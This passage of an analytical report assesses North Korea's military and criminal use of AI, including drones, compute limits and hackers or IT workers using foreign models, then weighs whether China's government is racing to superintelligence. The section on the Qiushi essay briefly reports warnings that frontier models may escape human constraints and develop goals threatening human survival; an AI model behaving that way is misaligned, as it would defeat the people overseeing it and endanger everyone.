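Hyuk Kim infers from the artillery shells that the researchers had real tactical combat in mind. The paper also cites a study of air combat by a Chinese scientist at a military institution. The evidence is reasonable but fairly weak, because the same three rewards would suit a computer game about tanks, and the paper's Korean title refers to a "combat game". Hyuk Kim also calls the simulations embryonic.

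The reactor research is more clearly civilian. Two scientists at Kim Il Sung University and their colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions found so far, to arrange fuel in a nuclear reactor so that no rod overheats. They reported that their version was faster and more effective than earlier ones. The two had worked together on more than ten projects since 2005, mostly on large power reactors. Hyuk Kim still recommends watching them because they also study how fuel changes as it burns, and used fuel contains plutonium.

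Hyuk Kim's main evidence on surveillance was an advertising flyer from the Yalu River Technology Development Company, which said that its security cameras used deep neural networks and that it worked with technology companies from more than 20 countries. Later evidence is somewhat better. In 2026, South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy concluded from university publications that the North likely had working systems for recognising faces, analysing voices and tracking objects on video, according to the Human Rights Foundation's newsletter *AI for Individual Rights*. These systems are useful to a police state, and none requires a frontier model. But published papers cannot show how many cameras in North Korea use them.

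38 North's February 2026 study, *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*, describes a programme that began with industrial automation, to make up for shortages of labour and materials, and now also serves hackers and weapons designers. North Korea's main spy agency is reportedly setting up AI units, such as Research Center 227, near the universities that train its hackers. These units seem to combine domestic research with skills that North Koreans pick up in remote jobs at foreign AI companies.

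According to the study, some of the military work is at an early stage, and North Korea often prefers adapting other people's software to developing its own. Parts of the study rely on an investigator's unpublished observations, so they are hard to check. But the preference for adapting software is plausible, since a poor country under sanctions gains little by rewriting software it can download.

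### How much the drones fly themselves

In March 2025, Kim Jong Un watched a test of exploding "suicide" drones that state media said used AI, as Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft* reported. He had ordered mass production of suicide drones the previous November. After another test in September 2025, state media released unblurred footage of drones hitting mock-ups of American armoured vehicles.

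The footage is decent evidence that the drones can hit a vehicle, but a drone flown remotely by a person would look much the same on film. Bruce Bennett, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, told The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* that it was unclear how much AI, rather than a human pilot, had controlled the drones, and that it was "quite possible that a mixture of the two was used". In one common arrangement, a person flies the drone close to its target, then software locks on to the target's shape and steers the last stretch. This helps against jamming, because the drone no longer needs a radio link when it attacks.

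Some South Korean analysts think the drones are more capable. Yu Yong-weon, a member of parliament's defence committee, thought they likely had rudimentary AI that learns the shapes of targets. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification saw signs of fully autonomous strikes and Russian technical help. Yu's description fits the evidence better, since shape recognition can run on a cheap onboard computer. To demonstrate full autonomy, North Korea would have to show drones finding and choosing targets without a control link, preferably while being jammed. Wreckage containing a suitable processor would also be useful evidence.

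Bennett also doubted that North Korea could make many drones, because sanctions cover much of the electronics. The country's first exhibition devoted entirely to drones, on 29 October 2026, suggests that it is at least trying. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) reported that photographs showed racks of small suicide drones, a flying-wing stealth drone, and mock targets resembling South Korean howitzers and American-type tanks. But the display does not prove that North Korea can sustain production, and ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026) noted that all the pictures came from the North Korean government and that independent journalists could not attend.

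Similar claims about missiles are even harder to assess. In February 2026, Kim Jong Un said the KN-25 rocket launcher used "AI technology". In 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026), Van Diepen writes that this could mean anything from targeting software to propaganda, and that nobody has seen a target-seeking sensor on the missile.

In October, Kim Jong Un's sister said AI allowed another missile to change course at low altitude, leaving "no way to avoid" it. South Korea's military replied that it could have intercepted the missile, according to New Vision's *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (2026). Both governments had an interest in making these claims. The manoeuvre is poor evidence of AI because North Korea had already built missiles that change course in flight.

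### Chips, electricity and a frontier training run

A North Korean team said it designed its licence-plate reader for ordinary processors because "too few computers" had graphics chips (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work, according to Daily NK's *North Korea releases details about development of real-time license plate recognition technology*. Laboratories at Kim Il Sung University used the GTX 980, an Nvidia video-game card released in 2014. The South Korean institute found somewhat newer equipment, most of it either dating from 2016 to 2018 or smuggled in second-hand. crypto.news' *North Korea weaponizes banned GPU to steal more crypto* names one card as the "RTX 2700", which Nvidia never sold and which is probably an error for the RTX 2070, from 2018.

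A rough calculation shows how far such hardware is from the frontier. The number of arithmetic operations needed to pretrain a language model is about

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it learns from. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A GTX 980 can do at most about 5 × 10¹² a second. If North Korea had a thousand of these cards and kept them working at 40% of that speed, they would take about 52 years. DeepSeek needed less than two months with 2,048 much better chips.

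DeepSeek V3 also took relatively little computing power to train. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading American model of 2025, is roughly 150 times higher. The same thousand cards would need nearly 8,000 years to train Grok 4, even ignoring the time they would lose exchanging data.

North Korea could probably afford to match DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $61 million, or 3% of the $2 billion in cryptocurrency that Tulsi Gabbard says the country probably stole in 2025. But export controls and sanctions make the chips hard to get, and there is no public sign that North Korea has such a cluster.

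Vu also considers electricity a barrier, since North Korea generated only 4.2% as much as South Korea in 2024. That is an average of nearly three gigawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre, like those American companies now build for AI, would use about a third of it. But 2,048 chips would need only about three megawatts, or 0.1% of the total. The shortage of electricity therefore rules out a frontier-sized project much more clearly than a small one.

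A shortage of data also limits North Korea's AI research, because most North Koreans have no access to the open internet and produce little text or video that researchers could collect. North Korean scientists have adapted by writing compact algorithms that work with little power and data, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025). This approach suits face-recognition systems but would not produce a competitor to Claude or GPT.

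### Rented chips, Russian help and open-weight models

North Korea could avoid importing chips by renting them from a foreign cloud company under a false name. Hyuk Kim warned about this in 2024 because sanctions and export controls mainly restrict physical goods, but did not report a case of it. A North Korean scientist could fine-tune a foreign model that recognises objects from the air on pictures of tanks, which needs so little computing power that it could pass for a student's project. A frontier training run would be far harder to disguise because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for months.

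Russia can provide combat experience and machine tools, which North Korea can't easily rent. The two countries' treaty of June 2024 lists AI among the subjects for cooperation. North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to help Russia against Ukraine, and South Korean intelligence says they have gained experience of drone warfare. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a defence agreement with Russia has brought North Korea newer computer-controlled machine tools, and North Korea has been developing an airbase at Panghyon as a centre for large drones. The tools and combat experience help with making and using drones, but do little to help with developing language models.

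Russia might also share battlefield recordings for training target-recognition software. Vu doubts they would suit Korea well, because the war in Ukraine has mostly been a land war with long periods of trench fighting. North Korea's navy, air force and nuclear forces would have to rely on simulations. The recordings could still help the software recognise tanks, including the American Abrams, which Ukraine has used.

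North Korea can most easily get around these limits by downloading an open-weight model. The pseudonymous writer cyberwarrior76 reports in *The Offline Turn* that a South Korean security company found a North Korean hacking group had software for running language models on its own server. The largest open models need expensive machines, but smaller ones can run on a single good graphics card. North Korea can therefore use AI that it could never have trained. This makes it more dangerous but no closer to leadership, because it still has to wait for developers in other countries to publish their models.

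### Dangerous without being advanced

Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, so North Korea does not need long-range or very advanced drones to threaten it. Cheap, reasonably accurate drones could wear down South Korea's air defences if enough attacked at once. Bennett thinks South Korea and the United States will need to deal with such swarms, and recommends learning from Ukraine's defence against Russian drones.

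Vu is most concerned about nuclear weapons. North Korea threatens to use them first and, by Vu's account, has given field commanders authority to launch them in some circumstances. Its leaders might be tempted to let an AI system retaliate if they were killed or cut off. A badly trained system could mistake a broken communications link for an attack on the leadership, or a harmless object in the sky for a missile. No public evidence shows that North Korea has given AI this power, but if it did, its weak AI would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

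## North Korean hackers and IT workers who use AI

North Korea's hackers and IT workers use foreign AI models to invent identities, deceive victims and write code. This very likely helps them earn money and get into foreign companies' systems. There is little public evidence that it has reduced the US lead in AI.

### From application to payment

The IT workers are North Koreans who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send the pay to the state. The United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other governments described their methods in the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning of 31 July. The scheme typically has four steps:

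1. A worker forges identity documents or uses someone else's, then registers on a hiring platform or approaches a company directly.
2. The worker attends the interviews, or a helper does. Sometimes the helper even meets the employer in person.
3. The employer sends a laptop to an address in its own country. A helper there keeps it running, often beside many others in a "laptop farm", so that the worker can control it from North Korea, China, Russia or elsewhere.
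4. The employer pays into another person's bank account. That person keeps a fee and sends the rest abroad.

In June 2025, a supposed "AI architect" from Florida applied for a job at Nisos, a risk-intelligence company. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the CV repeated the job advertisement almost word for word and listed software that did not exist at the time of the jobs it described. The applicant's eyes moved as if reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers. Nisos then sent out a laptop, and its camera showed a closet stacked with machines. About 40 devices were on the network, roughly half of them in active use, and the group behind the application held jobs at several companies at once under different names.

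Language models can tailor CVs, translate messages and suggest interview answers. The 11 governments list awkward machine translation as a warning sign, but add that language models can now produce convincing profiles. The governments also tell employers to watch for video that looks artificially generated.

The workers may also use AI to do much of the job. The governments say that the workers often have high-level skills, but Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some apparently could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude. Both descriptions may be accurate for different workers. If Anthropic was right, North Korea can now place people it has barely trained in these jobs, which would matter more than using AI to improve their CVs.

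Unexpected questions still catch some applicants. Nisos asked its candidate about a hurricane that never happened, and the candidate reported minor rain and wind. *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (Park, 2026) describes a video that spread widely in April 2026, in which an interviewer asked a suspected North Korean to insult Kim Jong Un. The applicant pretended not to understand and then ended the call.

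In September 2026, the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and remote-control devices, according to the Justice Department's *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026). R. Joseph Rothrock, who leads the FBI's Dallas office, said each laptop potentially represented one company. The number of companies was probably lower than 187, since some of the devices were not laptops and others may have been idle.

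### How much money North Korea makes

The United Nations has estimated the IT workers' income, in figures that My Privacy Blog's *Justice Department Launches Major Crackdown on North Korean IT Worker Infiltration Scheme* quotes. A higher number comes from the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, an announcement of March 2026. American intelligence officials supply the figures for theft:

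| Source of income | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| IT workers | $250–600 million a year | United Nations |
| IT workers | Nearly $800 million in 2024 | US Treasury |
| Cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime | At least $1 billion a year | US intelligence agencies |
| Cryptocurrency theft alone | "Probably" $2 billion in 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence |

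The lowest estimates add up to $1.25 billion a year and the highest to $2.8 billion. Both totals are rough because the estimates cover different years and some IT workers also steal cryptocurrency.

Wages are hard to estimate because North Korea hides how many workers there are, what they earn on average and how much of it reaches the state. One American prosecution allows a crude check. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse two Americans of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, or some $43,000 from each. At that rate, earning $250 million would take about 5,800 companies, and $800 million almost 19,000. If the $3 million covers more than one year, as it may, even more companies would be needed. The Treasury's figure implies a scheme far larger than the one in this indictment, unless most workers earn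 much more than these did.

Analysts can measure cryptocurrency theft more directly, since anyone can follow the stolen coins on a public ledger and value them at the price on the day of the theft. The main uncertainty is who took them. A single theft can dominate a year's total, so a jump in that total is poor evidence that AI has made the thieves more productive. About $1.5 billion of the 2025 figure, for example, came from a February theft from the exchange Bybit that the FBI attributed to North Korea. North Korea also cannot spend everything it steals, because launderers take a share and governments recover some coins. Governments have not recovered much. In one set of cases, the Justice Department sought just over $15 million, less than 1% of the 2025 total.

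### Microsoft's ranking of North Korean groups

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (29 October 2026) ranks groups on a four-stage scale. Microsoft gives each North Korean group a name ending in "Sleet". The evidence below comes from the summary in IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026).

| Stage, from highest to lowest | Groups | Examples of the evidence |
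|---|---|---|
| Operationalized (AI throughout the group's work) | Jade, Coral, Jasper | Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three fake companies in one week. Coral Sleet built a process for hiding malicious code in private software projects. Jasper Sleet, the IT workers, used AI for CVs and interviews. |
| Accelerating | Diamond, Onyx, Pearl, Sapphire | Onyx Sleet made over 100 bait documents in two months. Sapphire Sleet's malicious software improved markedly. |
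| Expanding | Emerald | Possible AI-generated voice and video |
| Emerging | None | |

Microsoft considers adoption high overall but judges that people still direct the operations.

Investigators mostly see what the hackers produce and have to infer how they made it. The bait documents are the best evidence, because their file data show that Onyx Sleet created dozens within minutes, each with details specific to its target. No team could write that fast by hand, but an ordinary script that fills names into a template could, so the timing is stronger evidence of automation than of AI. The case for Jade Sleet is weaker, because Microsoft infers AI use from the speed and breadth of its false recruiting, which a larger staff could also explain. Yet Jade Sleet ranks above Onyx Sleet. Microsoft runs very large email and security services and may well have better evidence that it has not published.

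The ranking also differs from what Microsoft's own analysts expected. In a March podcast from Microsoft (2026), Greg Schlomer said that IT workers had taken up AI early because their small, decentralised teams could choose their own tools. He named Jade Sleet as one of the more bureaucratic groups that probably lacked this freedom. Seven months later, the ranking put Jade Sleet in the top stage with the IT workers. Jade Sleet may have changed quickly, or Microsoft may have learned more about it, since Schlomer had said the research was at an early stage. A second ranking by the same criteria would help to distinguish real change from better observation.

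### Kimsuky's AI experiments

In August 2026, the South Korean security company Genians published more direct evidence about Kimsuky (which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet), a hacking group under North Korea's main spy agency. Genians examined logs from a server that the hackers used both to carry out attacks and to test software, so it could see some of their tools as well as the results.

The hackers had installed three programs for running open-weight models on their own machines, which keeps AI companies from seeing their questions. They had set up one of the programs to answer questions using a collection of documents, and had also gathered speech-recognition software and components for building AI agents. Genians thinks such tools could help Kimsuky search stolen files and transcribe recorded calls, which would be useful if the group steals more than it has time to read. The logs do not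 show that the hackers had done either.

The rest of the material looks less advanced. The hackers had saved introductory guides from Korean blogs, including one on extracting text from audio. Genians found no training data and no sign that the hackers had trained or fine-tuned a model. Although they had software on their own server, they also typed questions in Korean, put them through Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT. North Korean spellings in the text they typed are part of the evidence for attributing the server to Kimsuky.

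Genians calls this "concrete evidence" that the group is preparing to build AI into its attacks. The collection of components suggests a plan, but people often download software that they never use. Genians also found that Kimsuky's ways of getting into a victim's computer had changed little in years. The clearest change was in the bait. Kimsuky used to send documents stolen in earlier attacks, but since early 2026 it has also sent polished ones that AI appears to have written. Genians depicts a group that is still learning, which fits Microsoft's decision to place Emerald Sleet below the others.

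### Money, access and American technology

Warnings about these groups often fail to separate three harms: lost money, access to company systems and the loss of the US lead in technology. The lost money is the best documented. From about 2021 to October 2024, one scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies, which then spent at least $3 million on lawyers, repairs and other costs, according to Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers fraudulently landed jobs at over 100 American firms*. Employers usually get some work in return for the wages, so these are not a pure loss. The 11 governments are more worried that the money pays for nuclear weapons and missiles.

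North Korean IT workers' access to a company's systems can do more damage than the salaries they collect fraudulently. Cybersecurity Dive reported that workers have used their positions to take sensitive information and cryptocurrency. Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* reports that the FBI's complaint centre updated its guidance in January 2025 after seeing workers hold stolen code and data for ransom once they were discovered. In those cases, the workers took technology to extort money from its owners.

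Theft would reduce the US lead in AI only if the thief took something valuable about AI and got it to a developer able to use it. Few public cases come close to this. The closest is probably one the Justice Department announced in June 2025, in which an overseas accomplice accessed the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen data included information subject to US arms-export rules. The breach was serious, but the contractor does not build frontier models and the data may not have concerned AI.

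Other cases show interest in people who work on AI, but don't show that anyone took AI technology. In June 2026, Jade Sleet's fake recruiters approached people working in AI, cybersecurity and blockchain. The "architect" who applied to Nisos never got a real job there. 38 North has written that North Koreans pick up skills in remote jobs at foreign AI companies, which would help North Korea even if those companies lost no secrets.

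The schemes are very unlikely to have reduced the American lead in AI by any measurable amount. Confidence is moderate at best, because prosecutors seldom name the victims and companies have little reason to identify themselves. North Korea could not train a frontier model with stolen research because it lacks the chips. It could sell the research to a country that has them, and the danger from a worker inside a leading laboratory would then go far beyond the salary earned. No public case appears to show such a sale.

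### New methods and faster old ones

AI has mainly made these groups faster. North Koreans were already taking remote jobs under false names and sending bait documents before language models could help. AI lets them do so in better English and with more targets at once. It also removes some of the mistakes that used to give them away, so employers and security staff have to rely more on how an account behaves than on how a message reads.

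AI agents could bring a larger change. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reported only early experiments with agents, limited by unreliability and the risk of exposure. By late October, the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet were using ARTEX, a free program released in July that divides an attack into steps and assigns them to AI agents. *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the state-backed groups using ARTEX, which include four Chinese ones, obtained high-level access to a system within minutes. But Microsoft also said that the program introduces no new attack techniques.

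The attacks in Google's November 2026 findings are a better candidate for a new method. Suspected North Korean hackers used AI coding assistants to spread malware at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). Such attacks depend on software that few companies used before 2023, and they become more useful to hackers as programmers hand more of their work to assistants.

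AI has helped least with the parts of the job scheme that need someone in the United States. A worker in North Korea can generate a fake photo and work history in minutes, but still needs an American willing to keep a laptop for them.

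## Whether China's government is racing to build superintelligence

There is little public evidence that China's government is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best human experts at everything. A government is racing if it tries to get there first and gives up other goals to do so, because it expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage. Some American officials say China's leaders want to beat the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a less advanced form of AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. China's leaders almost certainly want to lead the world in AI, and several Chinese companies say they want AGI.

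### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the Commission's annual report, proposes multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project priority for supplies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

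The Commission had plenty of evidence that China is ambitious, but none of it shows that China is trying to build AGI. The Commission cited a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014, a national programme of data centres, and military contracts for AI. It concluded that China hopes to "eclipse the United States across the full spectrum of national power". Critics pointed out that, in a report of almost 800 pages, the term "AGI" appears only in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

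Some of the Commission's own findings suggest that Beijing has other priorities. Chinese regulators make developers test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and submit a list of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A government that put speed first would probably not impose these requirements on its best developers.

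Critics also found careless mistakes. The Commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the draft, but they are not evidence about China's intentions. The definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It covers systems "as good as or better than" people but then requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so Congress could not use it to tell when its programme had succeeded.

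The Commission argued that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. That could be a reason to build AGI even without a rival, so the Commission could recommend an American programme without proving that China was racing. Helberg's statement about China is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

### What the Chinese government has planned and paid for

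China's State Council published its AI plan in July 2017. The plan calls for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth one trillion yuan (about $138 billion at the exchange rate the Commission used) and a system of AI laws and ethical rules. American intelligence agencies probably had this plan in mind when they wrote in 2026 that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. The plan's goals are large for an industry, but they don't suggest that the planners expected machines to overtake people. The plan is also a poor guide to what China's leaders want now, because it predates ChatGPT by more than five years.

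The main policy since then concerns adoption. In 2024, Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to bring AI into traditional industries. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says in an interview in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that the name stands for AI plus manufacturing, AI plus scientific research and so on. He says Xi Jinping sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether AGI is close. But he also says of China's leaders that AI is "far and away the technology they care the most about".

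The government spreads its money widely. One of its largest computing projects, Eastern Data, Western Computing, puts data centres in western provinces where land and electricity are cheap. By June 2024, the government had invested about $6.2 billion in it, and companies and other investors had put in more than $28.4 billion. At least 16 local governments were also giving companies vouchers for subsidised computing time. The national target was to raise total computing power from 197 to 300 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) between 2023 and 2025. Such programmes help thousands of users, but a government that wanted one enormous training run would do better to put its best chips in one place.

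Beijing has also accepted delays for the sake of self-reliance. It reportedly blocked imports of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, although computing power is probably the main limit on Chinese developers. Turning away useful chips is hard to reconcile with a belief that the next few years will decide the outcome. The government may instead be preparing for a long contest in which it can't depend on American suppliers.

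In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers installing restricted models on computers abroad, but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology already made public and would give open-source exports a simpler licence. The draft shows that Beijing considers some AI valuable enough to keep at home, but that would be true whether or not it is racing to build superintelligence. The exemption is better evidence of its intentions, because officials would be unlikely to let Americans keep downloading the best Chinese models if they thought those models were steps towards a decisive weapon.

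### What the companies want

Chinese developers are much more open than the government about wanting AGI. DeepSeek says AGI is its goal, and Moonshot AI says its goals are AGI and globalisation, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he is committed to building AGI. His remarks are fairly good evidence of his aims because he was not speaking publicly, although founders also have reason to sound ambitious in front of investors.

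Some Chinese companies are also interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with less and less human help. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

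Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to develop slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans are more likely to imagine software rapidly improving itself. Qian thinks each country's researchers favour the route that suits their resources. China has a strong robotics industry but too few chips. If Qian is right, heavy Chinese spending on robots could be part of an effort to build AGI, and Americans who watch only for giant training runs would miss it.

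Chorzempa thinks most people underestimate how serious these companies are, but describes them as fast followers that expect to benefit from American work on safety. A company with that strategy can want AGI without trying to be first. A company's goals are also weak evidence of its government's goals. OpenAI, for example, adopted AGI as its goal years before any American commission proposed a government programme.

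### What visitors to the laboratories saw

If the government were racing through private companies, its support should be visible inside them. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, told Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* that the state's help was indirect. He said local governments compete to help companies find offices and staff, but "don't have piles of cash sitting around to buy GPUs". He thought it would be "very obvious" if the state were nationalising a laboratory, and said this had not happened.

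Lambert reported that some laboratories said officials had told them to buy Huawei's chips, which they then left unused. Lambert also estimated that the companies could get about ten times as much computing power by pooling their resources, but did not expect them to do so. A government racing to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to force them to share. It would have little reason to make them buy chips they don't need, which makes more sense as support for Huawei.

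Lambert saw only what the companies chose to show. They wanted to impress Western visitors, and press staff sat in on the meetings. DeepSeek, whose founder is among the most committed to AGI, was the one company the group failed to visit. A secret government project might also be somewhere else, so the trip is better evidence about the companies than about the state.

### What the army buys

The Chinese army's known AI purchases are for narrower uses. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined almost 2,000 contracts that the army awarded between April and November 2020 and classed 119 of them, about 6%, as AI. Autonomous vehicles made up 38% of these, intelligence and surveillance 17%, and maintenance and logistics 16%. Only five were for command and control. The sample leaves out secret contracts and predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the army has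 since become interested in AGI.

China's army has strong reasons to want better AI. In April 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed the technology contest between great powers among six threats to China, according to Trivium China (2026). Chen also wrote that the use of AI in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran showed its "tremendous impact" on future warfare. But his examples, such as recognising targets and combining intelligence reports, don't require superintelligence.

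Party control of the military may make China's generals cautious about AI. The Party's Central Military Commission tightly controls nuclear and cyber weapons, and the USCC thought Chinese officials might hesitate to follow an AI system's advice. Leaders who fear losing authority to their officers have even more reason to fear losing it to an AI system. They might still want superintelligence if they believed they could control it.

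### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative.

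An earlier official sign of concern came in February, when *Superintelligence development* (China Daily, 2026), a commentary in the state-run English-language newspaper, argued that it was better to slow down than to risk an irreversible danger. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) says the government's safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In September, The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers describe. The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence of official thinking than the China Daily commentary, because *Qiushi* is written for Party members and China Daily for foreigners.

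The passage is still only one sentence in a long essay. Jacquesthibs notes that it may be the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Two months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing had dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering" and seemed more worried that people would use AI to disrupt society. But Qiushi's editors evidently did not regret the sentence, since they republished it on the journal's website on 27 November, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?").

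Qing Yuan does not suggest slowing down. The essay recommends leaving industry room to experiment, using AI throughout the economy, setting red lines and keeping AI under human control. It proposes that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. It also complains that certain countries keep imposing unilateral export controls; China had drafted its own a month earlier. Most of this is consistent with the AI+ policy, and the essay does not call for China to reach superintelligence first.

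The warning could support either view of China's intentions. The Party's journal now treats a sudden leap to superintelligence as possible, which weakens the earlier argument that Beijing was not racing because its leaders did not believe in such a leap. Leaders who believe in it might want international limits, or they might decide that they cannot let the United States reach superintelligence first.

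### Which reading the evidence supports

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and others think that Beijing wants to spread AI through the economy and is not racing for a decisive breakthrough. The AI+ policy, the scattered spending, the limits on chip imports and the continued release of open models support this view. The answer also depends on whether China's leaders believe that the winner would gain a lasting advantage. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give any country a "decisive strategic advantage", and says that specialists in nuclear security find the idea hard to accept. China's leaders could reach a different conclusion, but no public document shows that they have.

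In *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that no single nation can control AI because it depends on supply chains and talent from many countries. This argument against racing does not show that Beijing accepts it.

One reply from people who suspect a race is that a government would keep it secret. China has run national weapons programmes before, including Project 596, which produced its first atomic bomb in 1964. On this view, a 2017 plan and speeches about shared benefits are weak evidence of what leaders have decided in private.

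Bayes' rule, used above for the Megaspeed allegations, shows how much this reply achieves. Suppose someone starts with even odds that China's government is racing. If it were, the chance that public documents would not mention it might be 70%. If it were not, the chance might be 95%. The documents' silence then lowers the probability of a race only from 50% to about 42%. Signs that are harder to hide matter more. Suppose that outsiders would have a 20% chance of seeing no concentration of chips, money and staff during a race, and a 90% chance if there were none. The probability then falls to about 14%:

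odds = 1 × (0.70 / 0.95) × (0.20 / 0.90) ≈ 0.16

These inputs are illustrative, and the calculation treats the two kinds of evidence as independent. If a race could go unnoticed half the time, the answer would be about 29%.

The other reply is that the United States could face a Chinese AGI even if Beijing had no plan to build one. If DeepSeek or Moonshot built AGI with the help of subsidised computing and friendly local officials, the government could take control of it afterwards. This argument is serious because Chinese law already obliges companies to help with intelligence work. But it concerns what companies might achieve rather than what the government intends, and those companies trail American developers by months and have far less compute. The difference also matters for diplomacy, because a government committed to winning would probably reject limits on AI, while one that merely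 tolerates its companies' ambitions might accept them.

On the public evidence, it is unlikely that China's government was racing to build superintelligence in late 2026. Confidence is low, because leaders could have secretly decided to do so too recently for the effects to be visible.

### Signs that would settle the question

The best evidence that China's government is racing to build superintelligence would be actions that make sense only if being first mattered more to it than adoption, profit or self-reliance. More chip subsidies, new data centres and speeches about leading the world would be weak evidence, since they would also help to spread AI through the economy.

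| Sign of a race | What the government would be giving up | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| It moves chips and researchers from several companies to one project | Competition and variety | Lambert saw no pooling |
| It lets developers import every foreign chip they can get | Support for Huawei and self-reliance | It reportedly blocked the H20 in 2025 |
| It orders leading developers to stop publishing their weights | Foreign users and influence | Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026 |
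| The army pays for a frontier model of its own | Money for drones, surveillance and other weapons | Known contracts, from 2020, are for narrower uses |

One of these signs alone could mislead. A developer might stop releasing its models openly to earn more money, as American companies do, and officials might allow more Nvidia chip imports because Huawei could not make enough. Several changes within a few months would be much harder to explain without a race. Satellite pictures would help less than they did with missile sites, because a large data centre looks much the same whether it is training a superintelligence or running a shopping app.

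The best evidence against a race would be China accepting limits on self-improving AI and letting outsiders check its compliance. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

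## Three past alarms about a rival's technology

American analysts have both underestimated and overestimated rivals' technology. In the 1940s, they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. In early 1960, they predicted that the Soviet Union would have at least 140 long-range missile launchers by mid-1961, but it had four. In the 1980s, some American and British experts feared that Japan would take the lead in AI, but it did not.

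### The Soviet atomic bomb

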